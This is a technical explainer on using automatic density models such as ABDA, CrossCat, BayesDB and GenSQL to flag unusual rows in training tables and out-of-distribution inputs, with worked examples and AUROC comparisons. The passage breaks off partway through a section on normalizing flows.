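# Density models as automatic screens for unusual training data and out-of-distribution inputs to AI systems

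## What makes a record unusual, and why would anyone screen AI data for it?

A density model is a statistical model, fitted to a collection of records, that gives any record a probability, or a probability density where the values are continuous. The fitted model would rarely produce records with very low values, so analysts treat them as candidates for review. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists fraud, network intrusion, industrial damage and disease outbreaks among the targets for detectors of unusual records. An automatic density model also chooses its own structure and distributions, so the user can give it a mixed table, whose columns have different types such as real numbers, counts and categories, without designing a model first.

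Builders of AI systems could screen the training set to catch corrupted or out-of-place examples before the system learns from them. They could also screen the inputs that reach the system after release, because a system trained on one kind of data can go wrong on another. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes how flagging an unusual input is meant to let the user judge whether to trust the result and gather more information if necessary. It names medical decisions and self-driving vehicles as settings where this can be critical.

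### Density, log-likelihood and a threshold

For example, a table might have a single column, the height of adults in centimetres, and the fitted model might be a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 10. Under this model, the probability of a height between 169.5 and 170.5 cm is about 4%, but the probability of any exact height is zero. For continuous columns, the model therefore uses density, which is probability per unit of the column. The density at 170 cm is about 0.040 per centimetre. A column of categories, such as blood group, does not need density because each category has its own probability.

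Densities become tiny once a table has many columns, so analysts work with logarithms. The log-likelihood of a record is the logarithm of the probability or density that the fitted model assigns to it. The log-likelihoods of three people in the example, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Height | Density per cm | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0.040 | −3.2 |
| 190 cm | 0.0054 | −5.2 |
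| 210 cm | 0.000013 | −11.2 |

A density value means little on its own because it depends on the units. If the clinic recorded heights in metres instead of centimetres, every density would be a hundred times larger and every log-likelihood would rise by 4.6. The three people would stay in the same order, and the screen uses only the order. Le Lan and Dinh show, however, that a nonlinear rescaling of a column can change the order too.

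To turn the order into a decision, the user picks a threshold and flags every record below it. *Multilevel Anomaly Detection for Mixed Data* (Do, Tran and Venkatesh, 2016) applies this rule to tables with mixed data types. A common threshold keeps 95% of the distribution. For a Gaussian, that share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the screen flags the one ordinary adult in twenty who is shorter than 150.4 cm or taller than 189.6 cm. The log-likelihood of those heights is below about −5.1.

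Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution, so the 95% figure alone does not determine which people to flag. A screen could flag the 5% of adults closest to 170 cm and keep everyone else. The case for flagging the low-density end instead, which seems clearly better, depends on an assumption about where the unwanted records lie.

### Rare, foreign and wrong

A height of 210 cm is rare, but it may be a correct measurement of a healthy person from the same population as everybody else. A density directly measures only how rare a record is under the model, while users usually care about something else, such as whether the record is an error or comes from a different population.

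People screening data may want to know whether a record comes from a different distribution than the reference data. Such a record is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and it need not be rare. Suppose a faulty instrument sticks and sends readings around 170 cm with a standard deviation of only 1 cm. Under the fitted model, these readings have a higher average log-likelihood (−3.23) than the heights of real adults (−3.72). In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) use a similar pair of Gaussians to argue that such a result follows from basic probability and is not a paradox. They consider low density a reasonable test for outliers, but think density is unsuitable for telling two distributions apart.

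Users may instead care whether a record is wrong or does harm. If a clerk types 172 cm for a patient who is 158 cm tall, the record is false, but no density over heights will pick it out because 172 cm falls where heights are most common. Some of the rarest records are also the most valuable, such as those of cancer patients who survive for a very long time, an example Ruff and colleagues mention. What counts as an anomaly also depends on the user's purpose. In hospital records of births, Do and colleagues treated preterm births as the anomalies because of what prematurity means for the baby. These births were neither errors nor rare, making up 10.9% of the cases under the usual definition of birth before 37 weeks.

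Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as any point whose density under the true distribution of normal data is at or below a threshold. This is convenient for theory, but it makes a perfect density screen correct by definition, so it can't be used to test whether low density is a good sign of an anomaly. For judging a screen, it is more useful to define an anomaly as a record that does not belong with the rest by some standard that matters to the user, whether or not its density is low. Whether low density finds anomalies can then be tested, and the answer depends on the data.

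### Rows inside the fit and rows that arrive later

The time at which a row arrives matters too. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, separates two tasks on this basis. In outlier detection the data used for the fit already contain the unusual rows, and the analyst wants to find them there. In novelty detection the analyst fits the model to clean reference data and then asks whether a new row is unusual. (Some authors use the words differently. For Ruff and colleagues, in a collection of cats, a rare breed is an outlier, a newly created breed is a novelty and a dog is an anomaly.)

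Screening a training set is outlier detection. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution detection I* describes an analyst who receives a single unlabelled dataset, never a clean one, and often wants to remove noisy rows before using the rest. Unlabelled anomalies in the data used to fit the detector are called contamination. They make the task harder because each row in the fit pulls the model towards itself. A flexible model can give even a bizarre row a small bump of density, so the row looks less strange than it would if it had been left out of the fit. For this reason, scikit-learn warns users of one of its detectors not to score the training rows when it is set up for novelty detection, which would give wrong results.

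The difference is clearest when bad rows come in groups. Suppose a broken import writes five hundred near-copies of one corrupted record into a training set. A model fitted to that set will learn the copies as an ordinary cluster and give them a fairly high density. A model fitted to clean data before the copies arrived would have given them all a low density. According to the scikit-learn guide, the library's outlier detectors assume that outliers do not form a dense cluster, whereas novelties can form one as long as it lies where the reference data are sparse.

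Screening the inputs of a released system is, in principle, novelty detection. But the reference data will usually be the training set itself, so the screen will treat any bad rows left in it as normal. Ruff and colleagues add that normal data can change, for instance when a hospital buys scanners from another manufacturer. A screen fitted to last year's data may then correctly flag the new scanners' images as different from that data, but those flags are useless to the hospital.

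### Measuring a detector

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal records wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. The area is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal record.

Suppose that two anomalies have log-likelihoods of −9 and −6, and four normal rows have −7, −5, −4 and −3. The AUROC is the fraction of the eight anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly has the lower log-likelihood. The anomaly at −9 is lower than all four normal rows, and the anomaly at −6 is lower than three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and reversing this ranking would give 0.125. A value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to get higher likelihoods than normal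 rows.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparisons but a poor guide to daily use. Whoever reads the flagged rows cares about precision, the share of those rows that really are anomalies. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common anomalies are in the data, and base rates differ enormously between test tables. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2023) includes a table called Chess, with 27 anomalies against 28,029 samples, and one called Bank, with 4,640 against 36,548.

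If a detector caught 90% of the anomalies in either table and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal rows, about 70% of the rows it flagged on Bank would be anomalies. On Chess, it would catch 24 of the 27 anomalies but also raise some 1,400 false alarms, for a precision below 2%. The AUROC could be the same on both tables, because it is based on comparing one anomaly with one normal row at a time and doesn't depend on how many of each there are. A developer can control the false-alarm rate, for example by calibrating the threshold on normal rows kept out of the fit, but not the base rate, which is the share of rows that are anomalies.

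The statistics also don't determine how many false alarms are acceptable. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, illustrates this with the screening of medical images for tumours. Tumours are very rare among the people screened, but missing one may lead to a death, while a false alarm leads to some further tests. A precision of 2% might be acceptable there, but it would be unworkable for a team that had to read every flagged row in a training set of many millions.

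### Bishop's proposal and the uniform alternative

The idea of using a density model to screen a neural network's inputs dates from the early 1990s. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, was motivated by the difficulty of showing that a network trained for industrial use would keep producing reliable outputs in routine operation. Bishop identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors. The paper examines how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, gives a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrates it by monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

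Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, proposed combining a classifier with a density model of the inputs to make fault monitoring robust to kinds of fault missing from the training data. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states of a system, set a boundary around them, and used the method to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

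Bishop's lasting contribution was an account of what a density threshold means. As Zhang and Wischik explain it, Bishop treated detection as a choice between two distributions: the one that produced the reference data, and another that produces everything foreign. Nobody knows the foreign distribution, so Bishop took its density to be constant, spread evenly over a wide area. Write p(x) for the reference density at a record x, u for the constant, and α for the share of foreign records among all those that arrive. Bayes' rule then gives

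P(foreign | x) = αu / (αu + (1 − α) p(x)).

Only p(x) varies from record to record, and the lower it is, the more likely the record is to be foreign. Ranking records from lowest to highest density therefore ranks them from most to least likely to be foreign, which is the reason to flag the records with the lowest density.

In the height example, suppose foreign values are spread evenly between 50 and 250 cm, so u is 0.005 per centimetre, and 1% of the records are foreign. A reading of 210 cm then has about a 79% probability of being foreign. A reading of 190 cm, which the 95% rule flags, has a probability of about 0.9%, slightly lower than that of a record picked at random. A record is more likely to be foreign than not only if its reading is below about 133.5 cm or above about 206.5 cm. A threshold that keeps a fixed share of the data can therefore be far from the one beyond which a record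 is probably foreign, and only the second requires a guess at α and u.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the result to AUROC. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which flagging the records with the highest ratio of foreign density to reference density catches the most foreign records at every false-alarm rate. If the foreign density is constant, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by low reference density, so no other score can achieve a higher AUROC.

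This all depends on the constant. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic detectors make the same assumption of uniformity without stating it.

The assumption fails for the sticking instrument. *FLatS* (2023) works through the same case in standardised units. A value at the centre of the reference data has a higher reference density than a value one standard deviation away, yet it is ten times as probable under the narrow foreign distribution as under the reference one. For the value one standard deviation away, the same ratio is practically zero. A density threshold would therefore flag the outer value first, even though the central value is more likely to be foreign. Some assumption about foreign data is still unavoidable. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of foreign data perfectly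 from the reference data alone.

A low log-likelihood is thus a useful warning only under three assumptions. First, the model must have estimated the density well enough to rank the records correctly, which Do and colleagues regard as all that detection needs. Second, anomalies must lie where the density is low, an assumption that Mahmood and colleagues attribute to density-based detectors in general. Third, the chosen columns must contain the information that distinguishes anomalies from ordinary records. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in the Antarctic but an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest. If the table records the temperature but not the place, even a good model will give equally cold days in both places the same score.

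## How does an automatic density model learn a mixed table and flag its rows?

To fit a density model to a mixed table by hand, an analyst has to work out what kind of quantity each column holds, pick a distribution for it (such as a Gaussian for heights or a Poisson for counts), find out which columns depend on which, and decide how to handle empty cells. *Automatic Bayesian Density Analysis* (Vergari, Molina and colleagues, 2018) presents a method, ABDA, for automating this work. ABDA takes a raw table and returns a log-likelihood for every row, along with the groups and distributions it found.

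### A two-cluster model by hand

Suppose ABDA models a table with two columns, age and employment status, and finds two clusters of people. Cluster A holds 70% of the rows. Its ages follow a Gaussian with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and 98% of its members are employed and 2% retired. Cluster B holds the other 30%. Its ages have a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 6, and 5% of its members are employed and 95% retired.

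Within a cluster the model treats age and status as independent, so it multiplies the density of the age by the probability of the status. It then adds the two clusters together, each with its weight:

p(age, status) = 0.7 × p_A(age) × p_A(status) + 0.3 × p_B(age) × p_B(status).

For a 38-year-old employee, cluster A contributes 0.7 × 0.0391 × 0.98 = 0.0268 and cluster B almost nothing. The logarithm of the total is −3.6.

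| Row | Cluster A's term | Cluster B's term | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, employed | 0.0268 | almost 0 | −3.6 |
| 74, retired | 0.0000017 | 0.0179 | −4.0 |
| 24, retired | 0.000155 | almost 0 | −8.8 |

The last row scores low because it combines age 24 with being retired. Almost all 24-year-olds belong to cluster A, and only 2% of cluster A is retired. Neither value is rare by itself, since about 30% of all the people are retired and the model gives age 24 a slightly higher probability than age 60.

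A model that treated the two columns as independent across the whole table would give the retired 24-year-old a score of −6.1, less than one unit below the −5.2 it would give the retired 74-year-old. In the two-cluster model, the gap is almost five units. Only about one in 500 rows drawn from that model would score lower than the retired 24-year-old, so a screen that flags the lowest-scoring 1% would catch that row.

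### Splitting the table into a network

The formula above is a small sum-product network, a density model built from layers of mixtures and independent groups of columns. A sum node takes a weighted average of its branches' densities, with weights such as the 0.7 and 0.3 in the formula. A product node multiplies its branches' densities, and each leaf holds a distribution for a single column. For the result to be a valid distribution, all the branches under a sum node must cover the same columns, and no two branches under a product node may share a column. The computer scores a row exactly by evaluating each node once, from the leaves upwards, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

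ABDA builds its first version of the network by splitting up the table. To test whether columns are dependent, it uses the randomized dependence coefficient, which works for both numbers and categories and comes from an earlier method, mixed sum-product networks. The coefficient approximates the highest correlation that two columns can reach after any transformation of each. It can detect a relation such as income that rises until middle age and then falls, which an ordinary correlation can miss because the two halves cancel out.

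If the columns fall into groups with little dependence between them, ABDA separates the groups and creates a product node. Otherwise, it clusters the rows and creates a sum node. It repeats this procedure on each piece until the piece is a single column or has too few rows to divide. In the age-and-status table, the two columns depend strongly on each other, so ABDA first splits the rows into two clusters. Within each cluster, the columns no longer depend on each other, so ABDA then separates them.

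Larger tables produce deeper networks, in which two columns can depend on each other in only one part of the population. For example, salary and years of service might be related among office staff but unrelated among people on a fixed national pay scale.

### A dictionary at every leaf

For each column, the user supplies a dictionary of candidate distributions. Vergari and colleagues used the Gaussian for real numbers, the gamma and exponential distributions for positive numbers, the Poisson and geometric distributions for counts, and the categorical distribution for categories. A leaf starts out as a weighted mixture of all the candidates for its column:

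leaf density = w₁ × (candidate 1) + w₂ × (candidate 2) + …

Each leaf learns its own weights and parameters, so the same column can follow different distributions in different clusters. On a table of 6,497 wines, ABDA separated the reds from the whites without being given their colour. It mostly fitted gamma and exponential distributions to two measures of acidity, but it fitted a Gaussian to one of them among the reds.

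To test whether the method recovers the right distributions, Vergari and colleagues generated 90 artificial tables whose true distributions were known. The log-likelihoods closely matched those of the true generators, and the method mostly chose the right distributions. However, they had built the tables by randomly splitting rows and columns and using distributions from the same dictionary the method chooses from. The result shows that the fitting works when the model's assumptions hold, but it may work less well on real tables.

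### Gibbs sampling

ABDA makes its initial cuts greedily, choosing each one without looking ahead, and outliers can distort them. It therefore treats the cuts as a starting point and refines the model by Gibbs sampling, which randomly redraws one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of all the others.

1. For each row, ABDA starts at the top of the network and draws one branch at every sum node it meets. The chance of a branch is proportional to its weight times the density it gives the row. An employed 60-year-old in the example would go to cluster A with a probability of about 96% and to cluster B with about 4%.
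2. At each leaf that the row reaches, ABDA draws one of the candidate distributions by the same rule.
3. ABDA redraws the parameters of every distribution from the values now assigned to it, and redraws the weights from the number of rows that took each branch.

The early rounds still depend on the starting point, so the user discards them. Vergari and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds in their density tests and discarded the first 4,000. A round took between 0.03 and 0.36 seconds on eleven real tables, so the slowest fit would take about half an hour.

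Each remaining round gives one plausible version of the model. ABDA scores a row by its log p(x), which it computes either from the best of these versions or by averaging over them. Averaging also lets the user see how much the versions disagree about a row.

Gibbs sampling can empty a branch that the data do not support, but it cannot add one that the initial cuts left out. Trapp, Peharz and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks*, removed this limitation by inferring the assignment of columns to nodes together with the parameters. Their networks often gave unseen data a higher likelihood than greedily built networks did, and their method did not need a separate validation set to choose settings.

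### Empty cells

A sum-product network can compute the exact density of a row's observed cells when other cells are empty. ABDA does this by setting the leaf values for each empty cell to 1 and evaluating the rest of the network as usual, which is equivalent to adding up the densities over every value the cell could have had. ABDA also leaves empty cells out of its measure of dependence while building the network. During sampling, it updates each leaf using only the observed values.

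Vergari and colleagues hid either 10% or 50% of the cells in twelve real tables and measured the average log-likelihood that the model gave to the hidden values. Hiding 50% instead of 10% made little difference. On a table of German credit applicants, for example, the average went from −1.54 to −1.55.

Empty cells cause a problem for screening because they can make a row look more ordinary than a complete one. In the worked example, a retired person's row with the age missing scores the logarithm of 0.299, or −1.2, while a complete, normal retired row scores −4.0. The incomplete row scores higher only because its score has one fewer factor. A user who ranks rows with different numbers of filled cells therefore needs to compare each row with others that have the same gaps, or score the columns one at a time.

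### Why outliers end up in tiny clusters or in tails

Suppose a table of a thousand people contains one with a recorded age of 140. If the row is assigned to cluster B, its age lies more than eleven standard deviations from the cluster's mean. Widening the cluster's Gaussian to fit 140 would lower the density of about three hundred ordinary ages, so the fit widens it only a little, and 140 stays far out in the tail, where the density is tiny. If the network has a spare branch, the row may be assigned there instead. Hardly any rows use that branch, so it gets a very small weight, which multiplies the density of every row in it.

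Vergari and colleagues found that ABDA put most of the known outliers in a table of space-shuttle measurements into very small clusters. The others lay in the tail of the distribution for one column.

However, rows in a small cluster get low scores only if they are also spread out. If a faulty form records an age of 0 for 1% of the people in the example, all of them employed, the model might give them their own cluster with a standard deviation of half a year. The cluster's weight of 0.01 lowers their scores, but the density inside such a narrow cluster is high. These rows would get about −4.8, slightly above the −4.9 of a normal 24-year-old employee.

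### Which cell caused the flag?

The model can help a reviewer see what is wrong with a flagged row by comparing each cell's marginal probability, which ignores the rest of the row, with its conditional probability given the rest of the row.

For the retired 24-year-old, the marginal probability of being retired is 30%, but the conditional probability given an age of 24 is only 2%, which is lower by a factor of 15. Conditioning on retirement lowers the density of the age by the same factor, from 0.0078 to 0.00052 per year. With two columns, Bayes' rule forces these factors to be equal, so the model can detect that the status and age conflict but can't identify which one is wrong.

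A third column can break the tie. Suppose it records whether a person receives a pension, as 1% of cluster A and 90% of cluster B do. The table below shows how much each cell's probability falls when the model takes the other two cells into account.

| Row | Age | Status | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, retired, no pension | 2-fold | 15-fold | no fall |
| 24, retired, pension | almost 1,300-fold | 15-fold | 28-fold |

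In the upper row, the age fits the missing pension, so "retired" is the odd cell. In the lower row, the status fits the pension, so the age looks wrong, perhaps because a clerk typed 24 instead of 74. Because this reasoning relies on the majority of cells, two wrong cells that fit each other could make a correct one look wrong.

In a table with dozens of columns, a row may be flagged because of a combination of several cells. Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2023), in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks*, search for the group of columns in which a flagged row is most unusual. Other methods have to fit a new detector for each group they try, but a sum-product network needs only one fit because it can leave out any columns the same way it handles empty cells.

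Lüdtke and colleagues search for a sudden drop in density as columns are added, rather than for the group of columns with the lowest density, because densities usually shrink anyway with more columns. For the retired 24-year-old, the lower of the two single-column scores is −4.9 and the score for both columns is −8.8, a drop of 3.9. The retired 74-year-old's score drops by less than 0.1 at the same step. Because the 24-year-old's drop is large, the search picks age and status together as the explanation for that row.

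The researchers tried two ways of searching for the columns that made a row unusual. A forward search adds columns to a small group, and a backward search starts with all the columns and removes them one by one. In the 21 artificial tables used for testing, each outlier stood out only in a particular combination of two to five columns. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of named columns that were correct with the share of correct columns that were named, and equals 1 for a perfect answer. With 100 columns, the backward search scored 0.61, the forward search 0.27 and the best competing method 0.15. The forward search scored lower than the backward search because none of the relevant columns looked unusual until it had found the others.

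On real data the forward search did better, averaging 0.64 against 0.61 for a neural network built for the task. This evidence is weaker because nobody knew the true explanations, so the test's creators took as correct whichever group of columns gave the highest score under another detector. They also compressed each table to at most ten derived features, whereas a reviewer would want to read about the original columns.

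Each node in ABDA's network covers some of the columns for some of the rows. Vergari and colleagues point out that a user can apply a threshold at any node to find where in the network a row becomes unusual.

### CrossCat's views and categories

*CrossCat* (Mansinghka, Shafto and colleagues, 2015) describes an older automatic model with a simpler structure. The model divides the columns into groups called views, then divides the rows into categories separately within each view. In a table of animals and their properties, one view held mostly anatomical columns and sorted the animals into mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians together, and invertebrates. Another held columns on habitat and behaviour and sorted the same animals into land predators, sea animals, flying animals and others. A third collected columns with no clear pattern.

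To score a row, CrossCat computes a mixture over the categories in each view and multiplies the results:

p(row) = product over views of [ sum over categories of (category weight × product of the column densities) ].

The age-and-status model has a single view with two categories. A blood group column would probably get its own view, and a row's density would then be the product of its densities under the two views.

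CrossCat infers the number of views and categories, so the user does not choose them. It assigns rows to categories using the Chinese restaurant process. Before the data are considered, the chance that a row joins an existing category is proportional to the number of rows already there, and the chance that it starts a new one is proportional to a constant α. With 1,000 rows and α = 1, the prior chance that a given row starts its own category is one in a thousand. How well the row fits each category then raises or lowers these chances. CrossCat assigns columns to views by the same rule.

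CrossCat's sampler can open a new category for a strange row at any time and keeps moving columns between views, while ABDA can only use the splits found in its greedy first pass. ABDA is more flexible in other ways. Its networks can have many layers, not just CrossCat's two, and it chooses among several distributions for a column. CrossCat uses one fixed family per data type, such as a Gaussian for every continuous column.

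The separate views matter most in wide tables. Mansinghka and colleagues generated ten related columns and added between 10 and 1,000 distractor columns that followed a different grouping of the rows. They then hid some values and tested how accurately several methods filled them in. An ordinary mixture model, which must use the same clusters for every column, lost accuracy once there were about as many distractors as related columns, because its clusters fit the distractors and modeled the related columns as noise. CrossCat was still accurate with 100 times as many distractors as related columns. The experiment did not test anomaly detection, but a model that has lost the relation between two columns can't flag a row for breaking it.

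CrossCat typically runs 10 to 100 independent samplers and averages their results, because different samplers may produce different structures. It averages probabilities, not their logarithms, so a single model that assigns a row a high probability can raise the combined score substantially. If nine out of ten models give the retired 24-year-old a log probability of −8.8, and the tenth puts age and status in different views and gives −6.1, the combined score is −7.9.

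### BayesDB

*BayesDB* (Mansinghka, Tibbetts and colleagues, 2015) makes models of this kind available through a database language. It adds commands to SQL, a standard language for retrieving rows that meet given conditions, for building a set of models from a table and querying them for probabilities. The system guesses each column's type, and the user can correct the guesses before fitting the models.

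Their demonstration uses a public list of about 1,000 satellites. They fitted 16 models in roughly four minutes and sorted the satellites by the predictive probability of each satellite's recorded orbital period, lowest first. The ten lowest were all in geosynchronous orbits, which take about 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes.

Four of the ten periods look like plain errors. Two satellites had a period of 23.94, apparently in hours instead of minutes, and two others had 142.08 and 14.36, apparently with a misplaced decimal point. A check on the period column alone would miss the 142.08, because some satellites do circle the Earth in about two hours. Catching that error requires the rest of the row, which shows that the satellite is geosynchronous.

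The same list shows that the ranking is rough. Three of the ten satellites had periods of about 1,436 minutes, which is normal for such an orbit, yet two of these ranked less probable than the entries with periods of 14.36 and 23.94. Mansinghka and colleagues do not explain these three entries.

Users can also add their own knowledge to the models. In *Probabilistic Data Analysis with Probabilistic Programming*, Saad and Mansinghka (2016) replaced part of the automatic model with a program based on Kepler's third law, which relates an orbit's period to its size. Their analysis then identified satellite records that probably violate the law. When users of their system request a density, they specify which cells to score and which to take as given, and they can override a recorded value for that request. A reviewer could therefore test a correction, such as 1,436 for 14.36, without changing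 the table.

### GenSQL and the clinical trial

GenSQL, a later system with a similar purpose, uses models built by other tools, whereas BayesDB builds its own. GenSQL accepts any model that can generate rows and compute densities and probabilities. In *GenSQL*, Huot, Ghavami and colleagues (2024) timed ten test queries on both systems, and GenSQL averaged 0.41 seconds against 1.77 for BayesDB.

Huot and colleagues' anomaly example comes from BEAT19, a COVID-19 clinical trial whose records cover participants' behaviour, environment and treatments. They used an ensemble of 12 CrossCat models to look for people whose body mass index (BMI) did not fit the rest of their record. The query's main condition was `PROBABILITY OF BMI UNDER clinical_trial_model GIVEN * < 0.01`, where the asterisk stands for all the other columns in the row.

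The query also kept only people with a BMI between 20.3 and 38.4, the 5th and 95th percentiles in the United States. A simple range check would already find anyone outside those limits, so whatever remained had to be unusual in context.

The query returned eight people, with BMIs from 33 to 38. All met the World Health Organization's definition of obesity, yet all said they exercised and rated their health as above average or well above average. Six had never smoked and two were former smokers. The lowest flagged BMI was 33 among those who rated their health as well above average and 35 among those who rated it as above average. Other participants with similar answers generally had lower BMIs.

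This applies the calculation behind the 2% probability of being retired at 24 to real data, and it shows that the query finds combinations that a check on single columns would miss. Huot and colleagues present the method as a way to look for probable mislabelling, but they do not report that anyone checked whether the eight records were wrong. A muscular athlete can truthfully report a BMI of 33, excellent health and regular exercise. Without known errors to compare against, we cannot estimate from this case how many flags were false or how many errors the query missed.

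### What "automatic" leaves to the user

None of these systems removes every choice, and some of the remaining ones can move a score a long way.

The dictionary determines how quickly density falls off in the tails. In a column of counts that start at 1 and have a mean of 4, a value of 20 has a probability of about one in 120 million under a Poisson distribution with that mean, but about one in 950 under a geometric one. ABDA weighs such candidates by how well they fit the bulk of the data, and it can only use distributions in its dictionary. Somebody also has to sort the columns into types. For their density tests, Vergari and colleagues labelled each column as continuous or discrete themselves and removed the binary ones.

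Priors, the assumptions built into a model before it is fitted to data, matter most where data are scarce, as they are around anomalies. In experiments, Vergari and colleagues used a prior that in effect adds ten imaginary rows to every branch of a sum node. If a node has two branches and one holds 5 of 1,000 rows, that branch's expected weight becomes 15/1,020, or 1.5%, instead of 0.5%. This raises the score of the five rows by about 1.1. Vergari and colleagues list choosing priors automatically as future work. Mansinghka and colleagues tried several broad priors for CrossCat's component distributions and saw little difference, but they judged the analyses as a whole, not the scores of the rarest rows.

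The user also chooses the columns. If the age-and-status table had a hundred more columns, all Gaussian and unrelated to each other or to age and status, they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 7 to the log-likelihoods, enough to hide the gap of almost five between the retired 24-year-old and the retired 74-year-old. The conditional probability of the status would stay at 2%, provided the model had recognised that the new columns were irrelevant. In a wide table, scoring each cell can therefore reveal an error that is lost in the score for the whole row.

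Sometimes a user has to override the model's findings about which columns are related. When Mansinghka and colleagues analysed a salary survey with BayesDB, the models found no link between pay and location. Experts on the subject considered this implausible, and the researchers added a command that forced the models to include the link.

Finally, the user has to set the threshold. ABDA ranks rows but doesn't supply a cut-off. The researchers chose the 0.01 in the GenSQL query themselves. Because BMI is continuous, 0.01 is a probability density per BMI point, not a 1% chance. A fixed density cut-off flags different shares of different groups. If BMI follows a Gaussian within each group, a cut-off of 0.01 flags about 4% of a group with a standard deviation of 5 and about 10% of a group with a standard deviation of 10, even when every record is correct.

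## How well does low likelihood find anomalies in tables?

Researchers need tables with labelled anomalies to measure how well log-likelihood finds them. They fit the model without the labels, score the rows, and then use the labels to compute the AUROC.

### ABDA on ten tables

Vergari and colleagues ran ABDA on ten tables adapted from classification datasets. Each table contains all the rows of one class, which count as normal, and a small share of rows from another class, which count as outliers, so the outliers are not data errors. One table, of thyroid patients, has 250 outliers among its 6,916 rows. The researchers fitted ABDA to all the rows, outliers included, and then ranked the same rows by log-likelihood, which is the task a developer would face when screening a training set.

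They compared ABDA with three standard detectors. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data is around a row with how crowded it is around that row's neighbours. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) builds a histogram for each column and combines them, so it is also a density model, but it treats the columns as independent.

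For every method, the researchers averaged the AUROC over several settings instead of reporting the best one. This is a realistic choice, since a user without labels could not pick out the best setting either. (A caption in the paper describes the results as log-likelihoods, but the main text and appendix identify them as AUROC.)

| Table | ABDA | LOF | HBOS | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
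| Kdd99 | 0.998 | 0.464 | 0.876 | 0.534 |
| Breast | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.458 |
| Satellite | 0.946 | 0.835 | 0.909 | 0.521 |
| Pen-local | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.643 | 0.441 |
| Pen-global | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.719 | 0.469 |
| Thyroid | 0.849 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.462 |
| Shuttle | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.985 | 0.894 |
| Letter | 0.704 | 0.866 | 0.605 | 0.634 |
| Aloi | 0.472 | 0.742 | 0.529 | 0.517 |
| Speech | 0.470 | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.456 |

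ABDA came first on five tables, LOF on four and HBOS on one. Over all ten, ABDA averaged 0.80, LOF 0.75 and HBOS 0.73. Beating the SVM means little, because the researchers used the same kernel width for every table, and that setting strongly affects the SVM's performance.

ABDA scored 0.22 higher than HBOS on Thyroid and 0.12 higher on Kdd99, a table of network connections that includes attacks. HBOS ignores relations between columns, so these gains suggest that many of the outliers in these tables are odd combinations of values, like the retired 24-year-old.

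On Speech, all four detectors scored slightly below 0.5, so none did better than guessing. That table has 400 columns and only 61 outliers in 3,686 rows. On Aloi, LOF reached 0.742 while ABDA did slightly worse than guessing. LOF can find rows that a global density ranking misses. Suppose half the readings in a column cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Only about one reading in 16,000 from the first cluster lies as far out as 0.4, yet the density at 0.4 (0.00067) is higher than at an unremarkable 127 from the second cluster (0.00052). LOF compares the density around 0.4 only with the density around its nearest neighbours, which are tightly packed, so it would give the reading a high outlier score. Such outliers may explain LOF's lead on Aloi, Letter and Pen-local, though Vergari and colleagues did not check.

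ABDA's most puzzling failure is on Shuttle, where it scored 0.786. HBOS scored 0.985, so most of the outliers must stand out in single columns, which should make them easy to find. Mixed sum-product networks, the earlier method that ABDA takes its initial cuts from, scored 0.950 without any Gibbs sampling. ABDA may have done worse because it put most of these outliers into very small clusters, where tightly packed rows can still get a high likelihood. Over the ten tables, however, ABDA beat the earlier method on six and averaged 0.80 against 0.75.

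### A normalizing flow on 47 tables

Ten tables are too few to show how often low likelihood fails to find anomalies. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) used all 47 tables with labelled anomalies from ADBench, a 2022 benchmark collection, so they could not pick only tables that suited their method.

Their density model is a normalizing flow, a neural network f that maps each row x invertibly to a point z = f(x). The network learns to make these points follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of a row then follows from the density of its point:

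log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around the row. Kim and colleagues used NICE, an early flow in which this term is the same for every row. With a standard Gaussian, the formula then reduces to a constant minus half the squared distance of z from the origin. In effect, the flow maps the normal rows to a round cloud, and the screen flags the rows that land farthest from its centre.

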